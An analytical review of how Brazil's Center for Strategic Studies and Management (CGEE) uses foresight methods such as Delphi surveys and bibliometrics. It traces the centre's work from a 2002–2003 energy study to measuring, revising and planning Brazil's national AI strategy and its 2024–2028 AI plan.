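# CGEE's foresight and mapping studies of artificial intelligence in Brazil

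## What CGEE is and how it studies the future of technology

The Center for Strategic Studies and Management (Centro de Gestão e Estudos Estratégicos, CGEE) is a nonprofit organization in Brasília that studies where science and technology are heading and advises the Brazilian government on policy. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) supervises it. CGEE has produced publication counts and indicators for the first national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy and helped write and monitor the AI plan for 2024–2028. It used older methods for this work, most of which it had described in print by 2005.

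### Founding, contract and money

CGEE dates from 2001, the year of Brazil's second national conference on science and technology. The first conference, in 1985, had tried to widen public participation in science policy. The second focused on innovation as a source of competitiveness and led to the creation of CGEE and the sectoral funds, which pay for research in particular industries. Carlos Alberto Aragão de Carvalho Filho, secretary-general of the third conference, wrote in the centre's journal, *Parcerias Estratégicas* (2004), that CGEE's job was to give the national research system the means of foresight, monitoring and evaluation. *STI Foresight in Brazil* (Cagnin, 2014), written by a senior adviser at the centre, gives the same account and adds that the purpose was to make such studies a lasting national institution.

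CGEE is legally a "social organization", a private nonprofit that does public work under a management contract with the government. The contract sets targets, some as small as a single journal issue. The imprint of the 2004 journal issue lists that issue as a target in the contract's fifth amendment, and CGEE's *Parcerias Estratégicas* (2005) carries a similar note. CGEE can also receive money for a single study. According to its *Prospecção Tecnológica em Energia* (2005), the sectoral fund for energy, CT-Energ, commissioned that study, and the FNDCT, a federal research fund, paid for it.

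The ministry is therefore both CGEE's supervisor and its main client. It can influence which questions the centre studies, and the answers will often bear on the ministry's own programmes. CGEE's private legal form gives it some distance from the government, but probably not much, since its targets and most of its work come from the ministry. None of this shows that anyone has distorted a finding. The influence is easier to see in the design of a study. The ten-member group that chose the criteria and the experts for the energy study included three people from CGEE, along with people from the Ministry of Mines and Energy, the state development bank BNDES and the funding agency Finep. Likely users of the study therefore helped decide what would count as a good answer, which makes a study more likely to be useful to them but less independent as a check on their work.

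### Foresight and forecasting

A technology forecast describes how a technology will emerge, perform or affect its surroundings at some future time. Marcio de Miranda Santos, then CGEE's executive director, and three colleagues reviewed the field in the 2004 issue of CGEE's journal. They cite a strict version that specifies a date, a technology, the capabilities at issue and a probability. Foresight is a looser and more ambitious exercise, a structured study of several possible futures, carried out with the people concerned, to inform decisions now.

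The energy study cites a forecast that world energy consumption would grow by 54% between 2001 and 2025, which anyone can check against actual consumption figures. It also examines which research Brazil should fund under three different ideas of what Brazilian society might value in 2020, a question that later measurements cannot settle in the same way.

Santos and colleagues consider a foresight study successful when its recommendations lead to decisions about priorities, lines of research or bottlenecks. By this test, an accurate study that nobody used is a failure. The test is incomplete because it does not measure whether the decisions were wise, but an outsider can apply it.

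### The methods

The 2004 review sorts the available techniques into nine families and recommends combining them. Quantitative methods need reliable historical series or standardized data. Methods that rely on expert judgement reflect the experts' preferences and the gaps in their knowledge.

Bibliometrics measures research by analysing publications and the links between them. An analyst picks a database, chooses search terms that define the field, and counts the papers by year, country or institution. The analyst then traces which authors write together, which papers cite which, and which keywords appear together. The results show who is active and whether a field is growing, but they are a poor measure of quality, and they omit papers that lack the search terms. They also don't show which science will become a product, and CGEE concedes that analysts mostly rely on experts to judge that.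 The link between papers and products also varies by industry. According to figures in the 2004 review, 90% of patents in biology-based industries such as pharmaceuticals cite scientific articles, compared with 35% in physics-based ones such as computers and telecommunications. Publication counts may therefore be a weaker guide to commercial computing than to commercial drug-making.

Patent analysis assumes that interest in a new technology raises spending on research, and that more research produces more patent filings. An analyst who finds filings rising in a technical class therefore infers that a new technology is coming. Either assumption can be wrong. A company may keep its method secret and file nothing, or file defensively and inflate the count. A filing is also only an application, which the patent office may refuse. Interpreting the numbers therefore requires judgement.

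A scenario is a consistent account of a possible future and how the present could lead to it. In one common procedure, a team starts with a decision, lists the local factors and wider forces that affect it, and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. The team then writes a few storylines around the highest-ranked forces, works out what each would mean for the decision, and picks signs to watch for. Exploratory scenarios extend past and present trends in different directions, while normative scenarios describe a future that a group wants and could plausibly reach. Comparing scenarios can reveal that a plan works in only one future, but not which future will happen.

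A technology roadmap is a dated chart that links a goal to the research, products and policies needed to reach it. It usually has time along the bottom and layers for markets, products and technologies. CGEE describes three phases. First, the team establishes why it needs a roadmap, who must take part and what the roadmap will cover. In industry, agreeing on this scope is the hardest and slowest step. Next, the team chooses the product or system to focus on, sets critical requirements and targets, identifies technologies that could meet them, and recommends which to pursue and by when. In the last phase, outsiders critique the draft and the team writes a plan for carrying it out and revising it. Motorola made the technique popular, and the article's examples include a Philips product plan and a NASA research programme. A roadmap shows what would have to happen by when and is good at exposing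 gaps, such as a product due before the technology it needs, but it does not predict that the goal will be met.

Expert panels and workshops bring people from companies, universities, government and civil society together to study a question and make recommendations. Participants can debate the question and bring out knowledge that nobody has written down. The results depend heavily on who is invited, and as the number of participants grows, the event becomes more formal and the discussion less substantial. The 2004 review also warns panels against pursuing consensus to the point of eliminating all disagreement.

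A Delphi survey collects experts' opinions without bringing them together in a meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation in the United States developed it around 1950. In the original form, the first round is open, and the experts say which questions matter. The coordinators turn the replies into questions with fixed scales, collect the answers, and send back the mean or median with a measure of spread. Each expert, still anonymous, then keeps or changes the earlier answer and can give reasons. The rounds stop when the answers stop changing, usually after three or four. The results show what the experts think and how far they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts can share a mistake, and a panel also seems more united if the dissenters stop replying.

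### A worked example: the energy study of 2002–2003

The energy study was meant to show CT-Energ which technologies deserved research money over the following 20 years. CGEE first surveyed the state of the art, then combined topics from an earlier ministry database, similar exercises in Brazil and abroad, and energy scenarios. After specialists debated the topics, 63 remained: 30 on generating electricity, 16 on fuels, and 17 on transmission, storage, planning and efficient use.

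The Delphi questionnaire had 22 questions on each topic, including questions on costs, risks, jobs, emissions and regional development. Two control questions covered the experts' knowledge of the subject and their overall opinion of the topic. CGEE chose 149 people, and 73 answered the first round. Of those, 37 finished the second, in which they could see the group's answers and revise their own. These 37 were a quarter of the people originally chosen and were spread over three panels. CGEE stresses how well they knew the sector, which is fair, but they were a small group for ranking 63 technologies.

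To get from answers to a ranking, CGEE gave each reply a number (for jobs, from −3 for a large reduction to +3 for a large increase) and in most cases took the median. It regrouped the 22 questions into 17 criteria. The advisory group then wrote three visions of Brazilian society, centred on individual choice, ecological balance and social equality, and weighted the criteria differently for each. Some of the weights, in per cent:

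| Criterion | Individual choice | Ecological balance | Social equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost of energy | 14.7 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Natural resources | 5.9 | 13.2 | 4.4 |
| Employment | 5.9 | 2.8 | 11.0 |
| Security of supply | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Effect on generation and efficiency | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |

A simplified version of ELECTRE III, a French method for ranking options on many criteria at once, compared every topic with every other. For topics *a* and *b* it computes

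$$c(a,b)=\frac{\sum_{j:\,g_j(a)\ge g_j(b)}k_j}{\sum_j k_j}$$

where $g_j(a)$ is the score of topic *a* on criterion *j*, with higher meaning better, and $k_j$ is the weight of that criterion. A value near 1 means that *a* at least matches *b* on almost everything that carries weight. The final ranking comes from the full table of these values.

CGEE then tried to upset its own ranking. It pushed each vision to an extreme, counted the answers of better-informed respondents double, and finally weighted answers from one to four by declared expertise. Seven topics stayed in the top ten every time:

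- energy efficiency in industrial equipment
- energy efficiency in commercial and service equipment
- biodiesel from vegetable oils
- sugar-cane ethanol
- recovery of crop residues
- electricity systems for places off the main grid
- models for integrated energy planning

Industrial efficiency came first in nearly all the runs. Where social effects weighed most, biodiesel overtook it, mainly because of jobs and regional development.

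This robustness is somewhat impressive. Weighting answers by expertise made little difference, since eight of the top ten topics under equal weights stayed there under the strongest weighting. Fuel cells, which had had their own government programme since 2002, were one of the two that dropped out. But the weights in the last two rows of the table never changed, so a third of the total weight was the same in every test. CGEE acknowledges that these fixed weights help to explain why efficiency did so well. It also suspects that the country's recent electricity rationing had raised the experts' opinion of efficiency and planning. If so, the last crisis influenced the panel's view of the next 20 years. The list ranks uses of research money rather than energy sources, and oil and large hydropower are missing from the seven, probably because respondents thought that research could add little to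 mature technologies.

Alongside the survey, CGEE mapped who was already doing energy research. Five specialists sent forms to at least 20 people in each field, and the respondents suggested further names. University groups typically had only three or four researchers and coordinated little with one another. The mapping was not intended as a census, but it provided a basis for the priority list, since a fund can hardly support a topic that has no researchers.

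The report recommended that CT-Energ use the results when allocating its money. The centre's own test of success requires a decision, so the recommendation alone doesn't show whether the study succeeded. A separate foresight exercise on fuel cells, whose lessons were used in the energy study, led more clearly to policy and became the ministry's Brazilian Fuel Cell Programme.

### From priority lists to dialogue

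Cagnin traces the history of Brazilian foresight from the 1970s, when it was mostly academic. In the 1980s state companies and BNDES began using scenarios, and the bank's 1984 scenarios proposed opening the economy, which Fernando Collor's government later did. The National Council for Science and Technology (CCT), created in 1985, revived interest in the long term, but its weak position and short-term agenda soon ended long-term planning. A new council brought the subject back in the 1990s. After 2000 foresight was regularly used to draw up science policy, usually sector by sector and often with Delphi surveys.

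Cagnin judges that these exercises, though used regularly, have had less influence in Brazil than elsewhere. He cites a 2006 thesis in which Antonio Luis Aulicino blames poor design, confusion about aims and a lack of public participation in all of them. The last criticism fits the energy study fairly well, because its 204 participants, from 105 institutions, were specialists, and the three visions of what Brazilians might want came from the advisory group.

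Cagnin distinguishes foresight that improves an existing system from foresight that questions how the system works, and he places Brazilian practice up to then in the first category. He describes CGEE as moving away from a single desired future with prescribed actions. The centre would still look for improvements to the present system, but it would also prepare for alternative futures and bring together people who disagree in order to find questions that nobody had thought to ask. He treats uncertainty as a source of new ideas as well as something to reduce. The new approach addresses the complaint about participation more directly than a better ranking formula could, but its results are harder to check, because a conversation that changes how officials think leaves less evidence than a list of seven technologies. Cagnin presents no finished study that uses the new approach, so as of 2014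 the change was mostly a plan.

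## 2021 to early 2024: measuring Brazilian AI and revising the first national strategy

CGEE began its work on Brazil's first national AI strategy by counting scientific papers and compiling a list of indicators. The kind of broad discussions Cagnin had argued for came later, when the ministry set out to revise the strategy.

### Why the strategy was hard to measure

MCTI issued the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA) in April 2021 and amended it that July. Its stated purpose is to guide the state's actions on AI research, innovation and ethical use (Diário Oficial da União, 2021). The ministry drew on a consultancy under a UNESCO cooperation project, a comparison with other countries and a public consultation that received about 1,000 contributions. EBIA has nine themes, which the ministry calls axes. Three apply to the whole strategy: legislation and ethical use, governance,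 and international matters. The other six are education, the workforce, research and entrepreneurship, use in industry, use in government, and public security. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence centers in Brazil* (Brandão, 2024) counts 73 planned actions across the nine axes.

Many of these actions call for encouragement and have no end point. Action 1, for example, is to stimulate ethical AI by funding research on it, and Action 25 is to stimulate dialogue between sectors. The lack of deadlines, goals and measurable indicators drew strong criticism from the start, as Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar recall in *Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024* (2024). MCTI had in effect put the problem off by making it an action, Action 27, to define general indicators and indicators for sectors such as agriculture, finance and health.

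The *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022), the monitoring report from the strategy's governance committee (Comitê de Governança da EBIA), clearly shows this effect. It is dated December 2022 but covers events only up to December 2021. For legislation and ethical use, an axis with 12 actions, the progress consists of two meetings, more than 30 participating organizations, some planned initiatives and a list of related projects. The education group went further and proposed its own indicators, such as the number of schools using AI and the number of workshops held, but without starting values or targets.

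Without a baseline, people can also easily credit a strategy with things that were already happening. *O Ecossistema Brasileiro de Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial* (Penna, 2025), a set of slides that the CGEE director showed at a Senate hearing, credits EBIA with 11 applied research centres. But seven of them came from calls for proposals that the São Paulo research foundation Fapesp and its partners published in 2019, according to Brandão, and many of the centres grew out of existing projects. It is more plausible to credit EBIA with the other four, which came from a 2021 call.

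### The publication count

CGEE's count of Brazilian AI papers fills the opening chapter of the monitoring report. On 5 December 2021 it searched the Web of Science, a large index of scientific literature, with this query:

`cu="brazil" and wc="computer science: artificial intelligence"`

The first condition limits the search to papers with an author at a Brazilian institution, and the second limits it to those that the index's editors placed in their AI category. The search returned 17,800 records, mostly conference papers and journal articles. The University of São Paulo (USP) led with 2,466, followed by the State University of Campinas (Unicamp) with 1,461 and the Federal University of Pernambuco with 1,276.

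Public agencies are the funders named most often. Authors named the federal research council CNPq on 4,364 records (about a quarter of the total), the federal agency CAPES on 2,982 and Fapesp on 1,625. The largest foreign funder, the European Commission, appears on only 210. The committee notes that these figures are probably too low because they depend on authors declaring their funding.

CGEE also mapped the links between papers. USP's main partners were the federal universities of Minas Gerais, Uberlândia and Santa Catarina. Brazilian researchers' foreign co-authors were mostly in the United States, Canada, Germany, England, France and Portugal, with India and China as more recent partners. The most common keywords were "classification", "algorithm", "machine learning" and "optimization", general terms that give little idea of what the research was for.

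CGEE's charts are labelled 2013–2022, but a search in December 2021 could not have covered 2022, apart perhaps from a few papers with advance publication dates. The committee puts the highest yearly figure, in 2018, at just over 1,400 papers. Even ten years at that level would give only about 14,000 records, so the yearly figures cannot add up to the total of 17,800. The query as printed has no date limit, so the total may include papers from before 2013. Overlaps between document types, which the committee does not rule out, could also have inflated it.

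The yearly series ends with a sharp fall in 2021, which the committee tentatively attributes to the pandemic. A simpler explanation is that CGEE ran the search before the year was over, and indexes take time to add new papers. The committee expected later updates to make little difference, but I would not conclude much from the fall.

The committee also took AI's lead over other subject categories as a sign of how much attention Brazilian researchers were giving it, but the lead probably results from how the papers were selected. The query selected only papers in the AI category, and one paper can belong to several categories. The 17,800 AI records therefore probably include the 5,236 for electrical and electronic engineering and the 4,470 for theory and methods.

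The committee calls the data incomplete and notes that the index's editors do not explain how they classify papers. It presents the count only as a demonstration of possible methods. It adds that a proper study would need specialists to agree on search terms for papers and technology codes for patents. Such a study would also need to separate AI techniques, the functions they perform and the fields that use them, as the World Intellectual Property Organization had done in 2019.

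The count of Brazilian AI papers depends heavily on how AI is defined. Brandão searched Scopus, another index, for papers with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 2,202 from Brazil in 2014–2018 and 3,367 in 2019–2023, together less than a third of CGEE's total. Brazilian output rose by about half between the two periods, but the country fell from 13th to 17th in the world because others grew faster. USP and Unicamp lead both counts, so the top of the university ranking looks fairly reliable, though Pernambuco, third in CGEE's count, is seventh in Brandão's for 2019–2023. The phrase search misses papers on topics such as neural networks that never use the term "artificial intelligence", so its total is no better than CGEE's as a measure of how much AI research Brazil does, and neither looks reliable.

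### The list of 56 indicators

Papers are only one part of what a national strategy is supposed to change. CGEE also drew up a list of 56 indicators in seven dimensions:

- adoption and use of AI
- knowledge production
- training
- skills and employment
- international agendas
- political debates and regulation
- trends and innovation

Thirty of the indicators concern knowledge production, including patents, the number of AI researchers and the journals in which they publish. Twelve concern adoption and eight concern training. The remaining dimensions have one or two each, with a single indicator for trends. The list is lopsided for a strategy with separate axes for industry, government and public security, probably because data on papers, patents and researchers already exist, while data on topics such as AI in farming would have to be collected. The list also has no indicators of investment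 or revenue, although one of EBIA's stated objectives was sustained investment in AI research and development.

Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, tested the list against what other countries measure. The four researchers, from three Brazilian universities, had contributed to the revision of EBIA. They began by choosing 13 countries, looking for leaders in AI, a spread of continents and some countries at a similar stage of development to Brazil:

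- Argentina, Chile and Mexico
- Canada and the United States
- France, Germany and the United Kingdom
- China, India and South Korea
- Australia and South Africa

South Africa had no formal AI strategy, which left 12 to compare.

The researchers then searched the strategies and related documents for each of CGEE's indicators, noting partial matches as well as full ones. Only Argentina, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Korea used indicators systematically. France, India and the United Kingdom planned to, and the other four neither used them systematically nor planned to. Argentina had more than 70 indicators but gave no data sources for them. Where a strategy had no explicit indicators, as in France and India, the researchers looked for planned actions that were easy to measure, so the matches depend partly on their judgement.

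For each indicator $i$, let $f_i$ be the number of countries that use it, $\bar f$ the average of these numbers over the whole list, and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. The rule for sorting the indicators was:

| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| Highly prevalent | $f_i \ge \bar f + \sigma$ |
| Prevalent | $\max(\bar f-\sigma,\,0) < f_i < \bar f+\sigma$ |
| Irrelevant | $f_i \le \max(\bar f-\sigma,\,0)$ |

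Most of the indicators appear in very few strategies, so the average is a little over 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. This puts the upper threshold between 2 and 3 and the lower one at zero. An indicator was therefore classed as highly prevalent if at least three countries used it, prevalent if one or two did, and irrelevant if none did.

The researchers kept the nine of the 56 indicators that passed the upper threshold. These include the number of companies using AI, scientific collaboration networks, total AI patents, AI researchers, AI papers, and postgraduates and postgraduate programmes in AI-related fields. Of the 30 indicators on knowledge production, 14 appeared in no foreign strategy. Pelissari and colleagues say the match was poor because few countries define indicators and many of CGEE's were very specific, such as publications broken down by AI topic.

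The researchers next reviewed the five strategies that used indicators systematically and added 21 measures that CGEE had missed, mostly on money, infrastructure and society. They also created new dimensions for investment in research and innovation and for research centres and shared facilities. The final list has 30 indicators, fewer than a third of them from CGEE.

The additions are a clear improvement, especially those on money. The cuts are harder to defend, because an indicator that is rare abroad may still matter in Brazil. Under the rule, CGEE's indicators for AI in agriculture, health and public security counted as irrelevant because no other country's strategy had them. But EBIA's own Action 27 lists agriculture and health among the three sectors that need indicators. The foreign strategies also date from 2016 to 2021, before the spread of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and four of the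 12 countries neither used indicators nor planned to.

In the last stage, the researchers marked whether each of the 30 indicators corresponded to each of EBIA's nine axes. Three indicators fitted none of them. Pelissari and colleagues treat a widely used indicator without a matching axis as a possible blind spot in the strategy, and on this basis they criticize EBIA's structure and monitoring and suggest changes to both. The mapping also shows that some axes have too few indicators. Public security has only one in the results table, although the accompanying text names a different axis. This shortage is partly a result of the method, since the prevalence rule had already removed CGEE's indicator on public security.

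A yes-or-no mapping shows only whether something about an axis can be measured, not whether the measure is good. EBIA also still had no targets, so even with all 30 indicators in place, the government could have said whether the number of AI researchers was rising, but not whether it was rising as fast as the strategy intended.

### The revision workshops

By late 2023 the government had decided to revise EBIA. Luciana Santos, the science minister, had asked for a proposal, according to MCTI's *8ª Reunião do Grupo de Governança da Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2023), the minutes of a governance committee meeting on 5 December. Ministry officials planned rounds of discussion with specialists, industry and government, and the committee also decided to hire a consultancy.

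Caroline Pereira of CGEE presented the centre's work on indicators at the same meeting. She told the committee that the lack of AI indicators, in EBIA and in Brazil generally, was a common criticism. She then compared indicators from selected countries with those that would fit EBIA, and discussed patents. The comparison was probably an early version of the one Pelissari and colleagues later published. If so, the people revising the strategy saw the indicator work more than a year before its publication.

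The discussions grew beyond the original three rounds. A first stage in December 2023 was followed by meetings with civil society, private companies, applied AI research centres and bodies attached to MCTI. On 9 April 2024, MCTI then ran a workshop for the public sector with support from CGEE and the Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services. Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, took part and published an account of the workshop.

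The participants had to supply material for a vision of the future and a set of objectives. They worked from possible "areas of opportunity" and "cross-cutting axes" from the earlier workshops. An area of opportunity was a sector or problem in which AI could do a lot of good, given society's needs, the bottlenecks in existing policy and Brazil's strengths. These areas were to be the priorities for investment. A cross-cutting axis was a principle or broad aim that actions in every sector should respect.

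This was much closer to a normative scenario than to the scoring in CGEE's energy study, and it brought in civil society as well as specialists. But no published scores or weights show how a suggestion became a priority. Some participants also had a direct interest in the result. Serpro proposed uses of AI in eight areas, from health to culture, and its representative reported that the company came up often in discussions of cybersecurity and a sovereign government cloud. As a public company, Serpro has useful knowledge of these services, but it is also a likely supplier of them.

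Accounts of CGEE's role differ. Serpro describes CGEE as supporting a workshop that the ministry organized, while Penna says EBIA was under revision "by CGEE" in 2023–24. Both may be right if the ministry was formally in charge and CGEE did much of the work, but Penna is describing his own organization and may overstate its role.

Brandão reported in April 2024 that the ministry expected to finish the revision by May, but it missed that date. The revision was still unfinished when work began on the national AI plan that overtook it, and Johansson Neto and colleagues described the revision as still in progress late that year.

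### The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory

EBIA's Action 17, which called for a national AI observatory that could connect with observatories abroad, did produce a lasting source of data. The group responsible for the governance axis chose it as the priority among the axis's 15 actions. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) and its operating arm, NIC.br, coordinated the group, and NIC.br went on to build and run the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory (OBIA).

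Under the monitoring report's plan, OBIA would track AI adoption, store documents on the subject and help Brazil's AI centres exchange information. Its data would come from researchers' CVs, official statistics, NIC.br's surveys, industry associations and automated collection from websites. The plan's seven monitoring areas are the same as the seven dimensions of CGEE's indicator list. When OBIA presented its progress to the governance committee in May 2023, it was preparing a pilot website and had four partners: NIC.br, CGEE, the São Paulo state statistics foundation Seade, and C4AI, an AI research centre at USP. At the December meeting, NIC.br was still arranging a budget and a full-time team for 2024.

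OBIA opened on 4 September 2024, at its first seminar. Costa's *Observatório Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (OBIA)* describes a website with indicators, publications and a guide to AI centres. For 2025, the OBIA manager planned a collection of documents summarised by a language model, and a hub where the centres could share knowledge and resources.

Most of the early indicators came from surveys and existing datasets, according to *On the Brazilian Observatory for Artificial Intelligence* (Meira Silva, Godoy Oliveira and colleagues, 2024). NIC.br's statistics centre, Cetic.br, already surveyed companies, government bodies and health services about their use of AI, so OBIA could cover adoption, which CGEE's publication count did not measure.

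CGEE's contribution is less clear. Meira Silva and colleagues list it among the external partners without giving it a particular task, whereas they describe C4AI's work in detail. C4AI researchers compiled 103 AI-related terms in Portuguese and English, starting from an OECD list and an international technical standard. They used the terms to collect 13,064 decisions from São Paulo's state court, then read 597 of them. Of those, 417 contained the term "facial biometrics", often in disputes over whether a loan contract signed by face recognition was valid. CGEE's clearest link to OBIA is the set of seven monitoring areas, though it is uncertain whether CGEE supplied them or adopted them from the observatory's plan.

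## From 2024: CGEE's part in writing and monitoring the national AI plan

On 7 March 2024, while EBIA was still under revision, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the CCT, the council that advises him on science, for a concrete AI policy. He said people had been urging him to set up an AI working group in his own office, but he would give the council the chance first. He guaranteed funding and asked for specific, feasible proposals on regulation, according to MCTI's *Ata da 2ª Reunião Ordinária do Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2024). The council approved a proposal on 29 July, as Serpro reported, and the president received it the next day. The proposal became the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan for 2024–2028 (PBIA), titled "AI for the Good of All".

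The final version took much longer. In January 2025 Helena Nader, president of the Brazilian Academy of Sciences, was still asking for a response to the proposal. The council's secretary replied that government bodies would review it before a decree put it into force, according to MCTI's *Ata da 4ª Reunião da Comissão Temática Setorial I* (2025). MCTI and CGEE had published the final version by mid-June, when the National Scientific Computing Laboratory (LNCC) announced it in *Final Version* (2025). The published text cites a decree for the committee that oversees the plan, but none for the plan itself.

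### The consultation

MCTI's executive secretariat led the working group that prepared the plan. The other members came from the council, several ministries, CGEE, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and universities. The group gathered material over about four months, as described in Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), the slides for the July meeting. Council members sent in 38 documents with more than 300 proposals. Six workshops, each of which produced a summary, brought together 300 participants from government, companies, civil society and regulators. Officials also held more than 30 bilateral meetings with public and private institutions. In all, 117 institutions took part.

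A ministry director's slides from August 2025 give different totals, 22 documents and 289 proposals (Valadares, in *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*). The ministry may have removed duplicates or counted differently, but it gives no explanation. It matters more that the record doesn't show how the proposals became the plan. In the energy study of 2002–2003, CGEE published its criteria and weights, so a reader could see why biodiesel ranked above fuel cells. For the PBIA, neither the council's minutes nor the published plan contains scores, selection criteria or a list of rejected proposals. Outsiders can establish little more than that the working group consolidated the material.

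The last round of comments left more of a trace. On 23 July the minister presented a nearly finished draft with 62 long-term actions, and councillors had until noon on 25 July to respond. MCTI's *Ata da Reunião Ordinária do Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2024) records what they asked for at the meeting, which a reader can compare with the published plan:

- The planning ministry and the association of community universities disliked the term "pilot actions", and the published plan calls them "immediate impact actions".
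- The same association wanted the plan to name more partner countries than Spain and China, or none. The published actions name neither.
- Two councillors thought the CCT could oversee AI without a new high-level council. The plan dropped the new council, but gave the job to an interministerial committee.
- The association also asked for "business innovation" to become simply "innovation", since innovation happens outside companies too. The old name stayed.
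- A representative from the Federal University of Minas Gerais said that new undergraduate degrees in AI were not essential. The plan still includes them.

So the councillors could make small changes to the plan, but two days was very little time for larger ones. The minutes are a slightly weak source because the council's secretary signed them only in March 2025 and they mention a name change made after the meeting.

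### What came from CGEE

Penna says CGEE organized the meetings and workshops and contributed its expertise. The published plan credits a CGEE technical team of three, with Penna as supervising director and Caroline Pereira as project leader. Pereira had presented the indicator work for EBIA in December 2023, so at least one person brought knowledge of the old strategy to the new plan.

CGEE did this work under its management contract, as part of a project to support the council's commissions. The January 2025 minutes include an example of such support. CGEE had produced a diagnosis of the national research system for one commission. The members criticized the text, and a CGEE representative agreed to merge their corrections and send a new version to two councillors for review. CGEE probably did similar work for the PBIA, drafting and consolidating text while the ministry and the council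 made the decisions. But it also had a seat in the working group, so it may have influenced the choices as well as the wording.

It is much harder to show that CGEE's studies shaped the plan. The most likely link is the claim in the plan's diagnosis that Brazilians completed more than 25,000 theses and dissertations related to AI between 2013 and 2022. The plan credits this figure to the Web of Science, the index that CGEE had used to count AI papers, and the years match the labels on CGEE's charts. But that index mainly covers journal and conference papers, so the figure may be a count of papers mislabelled as theses and dissertations. The plan's running text cites no CGEE study. Its data on AI adoption, energy and the workforce come from NIC.br's statistics centre, the state energy research company and an industry association, among others.

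The origin of the plan's structure is similarly uncertain. Penna counts the reduction from EBIA's nine axes to five, the more concrete actions and the explicit governance as improvements. These changes answer the common criticisms of EBIA, but anyone who had read the criticisms could have proposed them. Action 52, which would make OBIA the country's main source of AI indicators, is the action closest to CGEE's earlier work. However, EBIA had already called for an observatory, and NIC.br was already building it. Many of the other actions clearly started elsewhere. Ten of the immediate ones were existing projects funded by the agency Finep, and the health ministry was to run another seven.

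CGEE's contribution to the process is therefore well documented, while the contribution of its research is mostly a plausible guess.

### Actions and money

The plan has two kinds of action. Immediate impact actions apply existing AI tools to specific problems, ideally with results within a year, such as transcribing remote medical consultations or predicting which pupils will drop out. Structuring actions are meant to build capacity over the medium and long term, and they fall into five axes:

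| Part of the plan | R$ million, 2024–2028 | Share of total | Actions, July 2024 | Actions, 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure and AI development | 5,790 | 25.2% | 15 | 13 |
| 2. Diffusion, training and qualification | 1,150 | 5.0% | 14 | 8 |
| 3. AI for public services | 1,760 | 7.6% | 14 | 19 |
| 4. AI for business innovation | 13,790 | 59.9% | 12 | 9 |
| 5. Support for regulation and governance | 103 | 0.4% | 7 | 5 |
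| Immediate impact actions | 435 | 1.9% | 31 | 27 |

The first axis includes one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers and language models in Portuguese. The third includes a "sovereign cloud" for government data, and the fourth includes data centres and support for start-ups. Regulation has the smallest budget, although the president had asked for concrete proposals on it. This does not necessarily indicate neglect, since guides and expert networks cost little and Congress was already debating an AI bill.

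Official slides give either 27 or 31 as the number of immediate actions. The annex of MCTI's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025) lists 27 in the final version, of which 17 are new and 10 are the Finep projects. The July 2024 list also had four projects at Caixa Econômica Federal, a state-owned bank, which account for the difference. They were a poor fit for a programme meant to benefit citizens directly, since one of them bought GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, for the bank's own programmers. Valadares still used the figure of 31 after the final version came out, probably because he reused an older slide.

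The budget did not change when the four projects disappeared, although they would have cost at least R$43 million in one year. Either the ministry gave the money to other actions or nobody updated the total. The plan also names nine areas for immediate action, but the annex lists no actions for employment or for defence and security.

The headline figure of R$23.03 billion is best read as a projection of how much money might flow to AI projects, and it is considerably larger than what the government planned to spend outright. About 55% of it, R$12.72 billion, is credit, which borrowers have to repay. Another R$5.57 billion is grant money from the FNDCT, the federal research fund. The R$2.9 billion from the ordinary federal budget depends on confirmation every year. The rest comes from companies and other sources. Valadares gives the total as R$23.23 billion in one table, which includes an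 extra R$200 million for public services, and as R$23.03 billion on the next slide.

Some of that money would have been spent anyway. According to the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia slides, the largest Finep project was R$92.5 million in repayable funding for Take Blip's customer-service chatbots. That was more than a fifth of the immediate-action budget, and the chatbots were already in commercial use. EBIA's research centres raised the same problem.

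The final version is less precise about targets than the proposal. The 2024 slides gave each immediate action a budget, a responsible institution and usually a target. For example, an AI system to help the health service buy medicines would cost R$2.5 million and reach 10 health units in the first year and 50 in the second. The annexes of the published plan replace these targets with "expected impacts", such as greater accuracy in forecasting demand. According to the main text, each structuring action has a measurable goal with a deadline, but the annex lists none.

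### Visions instead of scenarios

Each axis has a diagnosis, a section called "Where do we want to get to?" and a list of programmes. The middle section is the only part that resembles foresight. It describes a future that deliberately goes beyond the current trend, with Brazil as a world leader or an international reference in every axis. In this future, Brazil is a global hub for data centres, it has reversed its brain drain, and developing countries have widely adopted its AI regulation.

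These visions are close to normative scenarios, but they lack a plausible route from the present to the desired future. They have no dates apart from 2028, when the investment period ends, and the plan describes no alternative futures. It mentions that other countries might restrict access to technology and that new data centres might overload the electricity grid. Both risks would have made good scenarios, but the published text does not examine what would happen to the supercomputer if Brazil could not buy the chips, or which actions would still make sense if electricity became scarce.

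The plan's clearest forecast comes from an industry association, which estimated in 2021 that Brazil would need 800,000 new technology professionals by 2025 and would be 530,000 short. The forecast period was nearly over when the final plan appeared, so the plan could have compared the estimate with what had happened.

In 2014 CGEE said, through Cagnin, that it meant to move away from a single desired future. Judging by the PBIA, it had not done so, at least when the government wanted a plan quickly. Four months is a short time for scenario work, though, and a president who wants feasible proposals may not want to read about three different futures.

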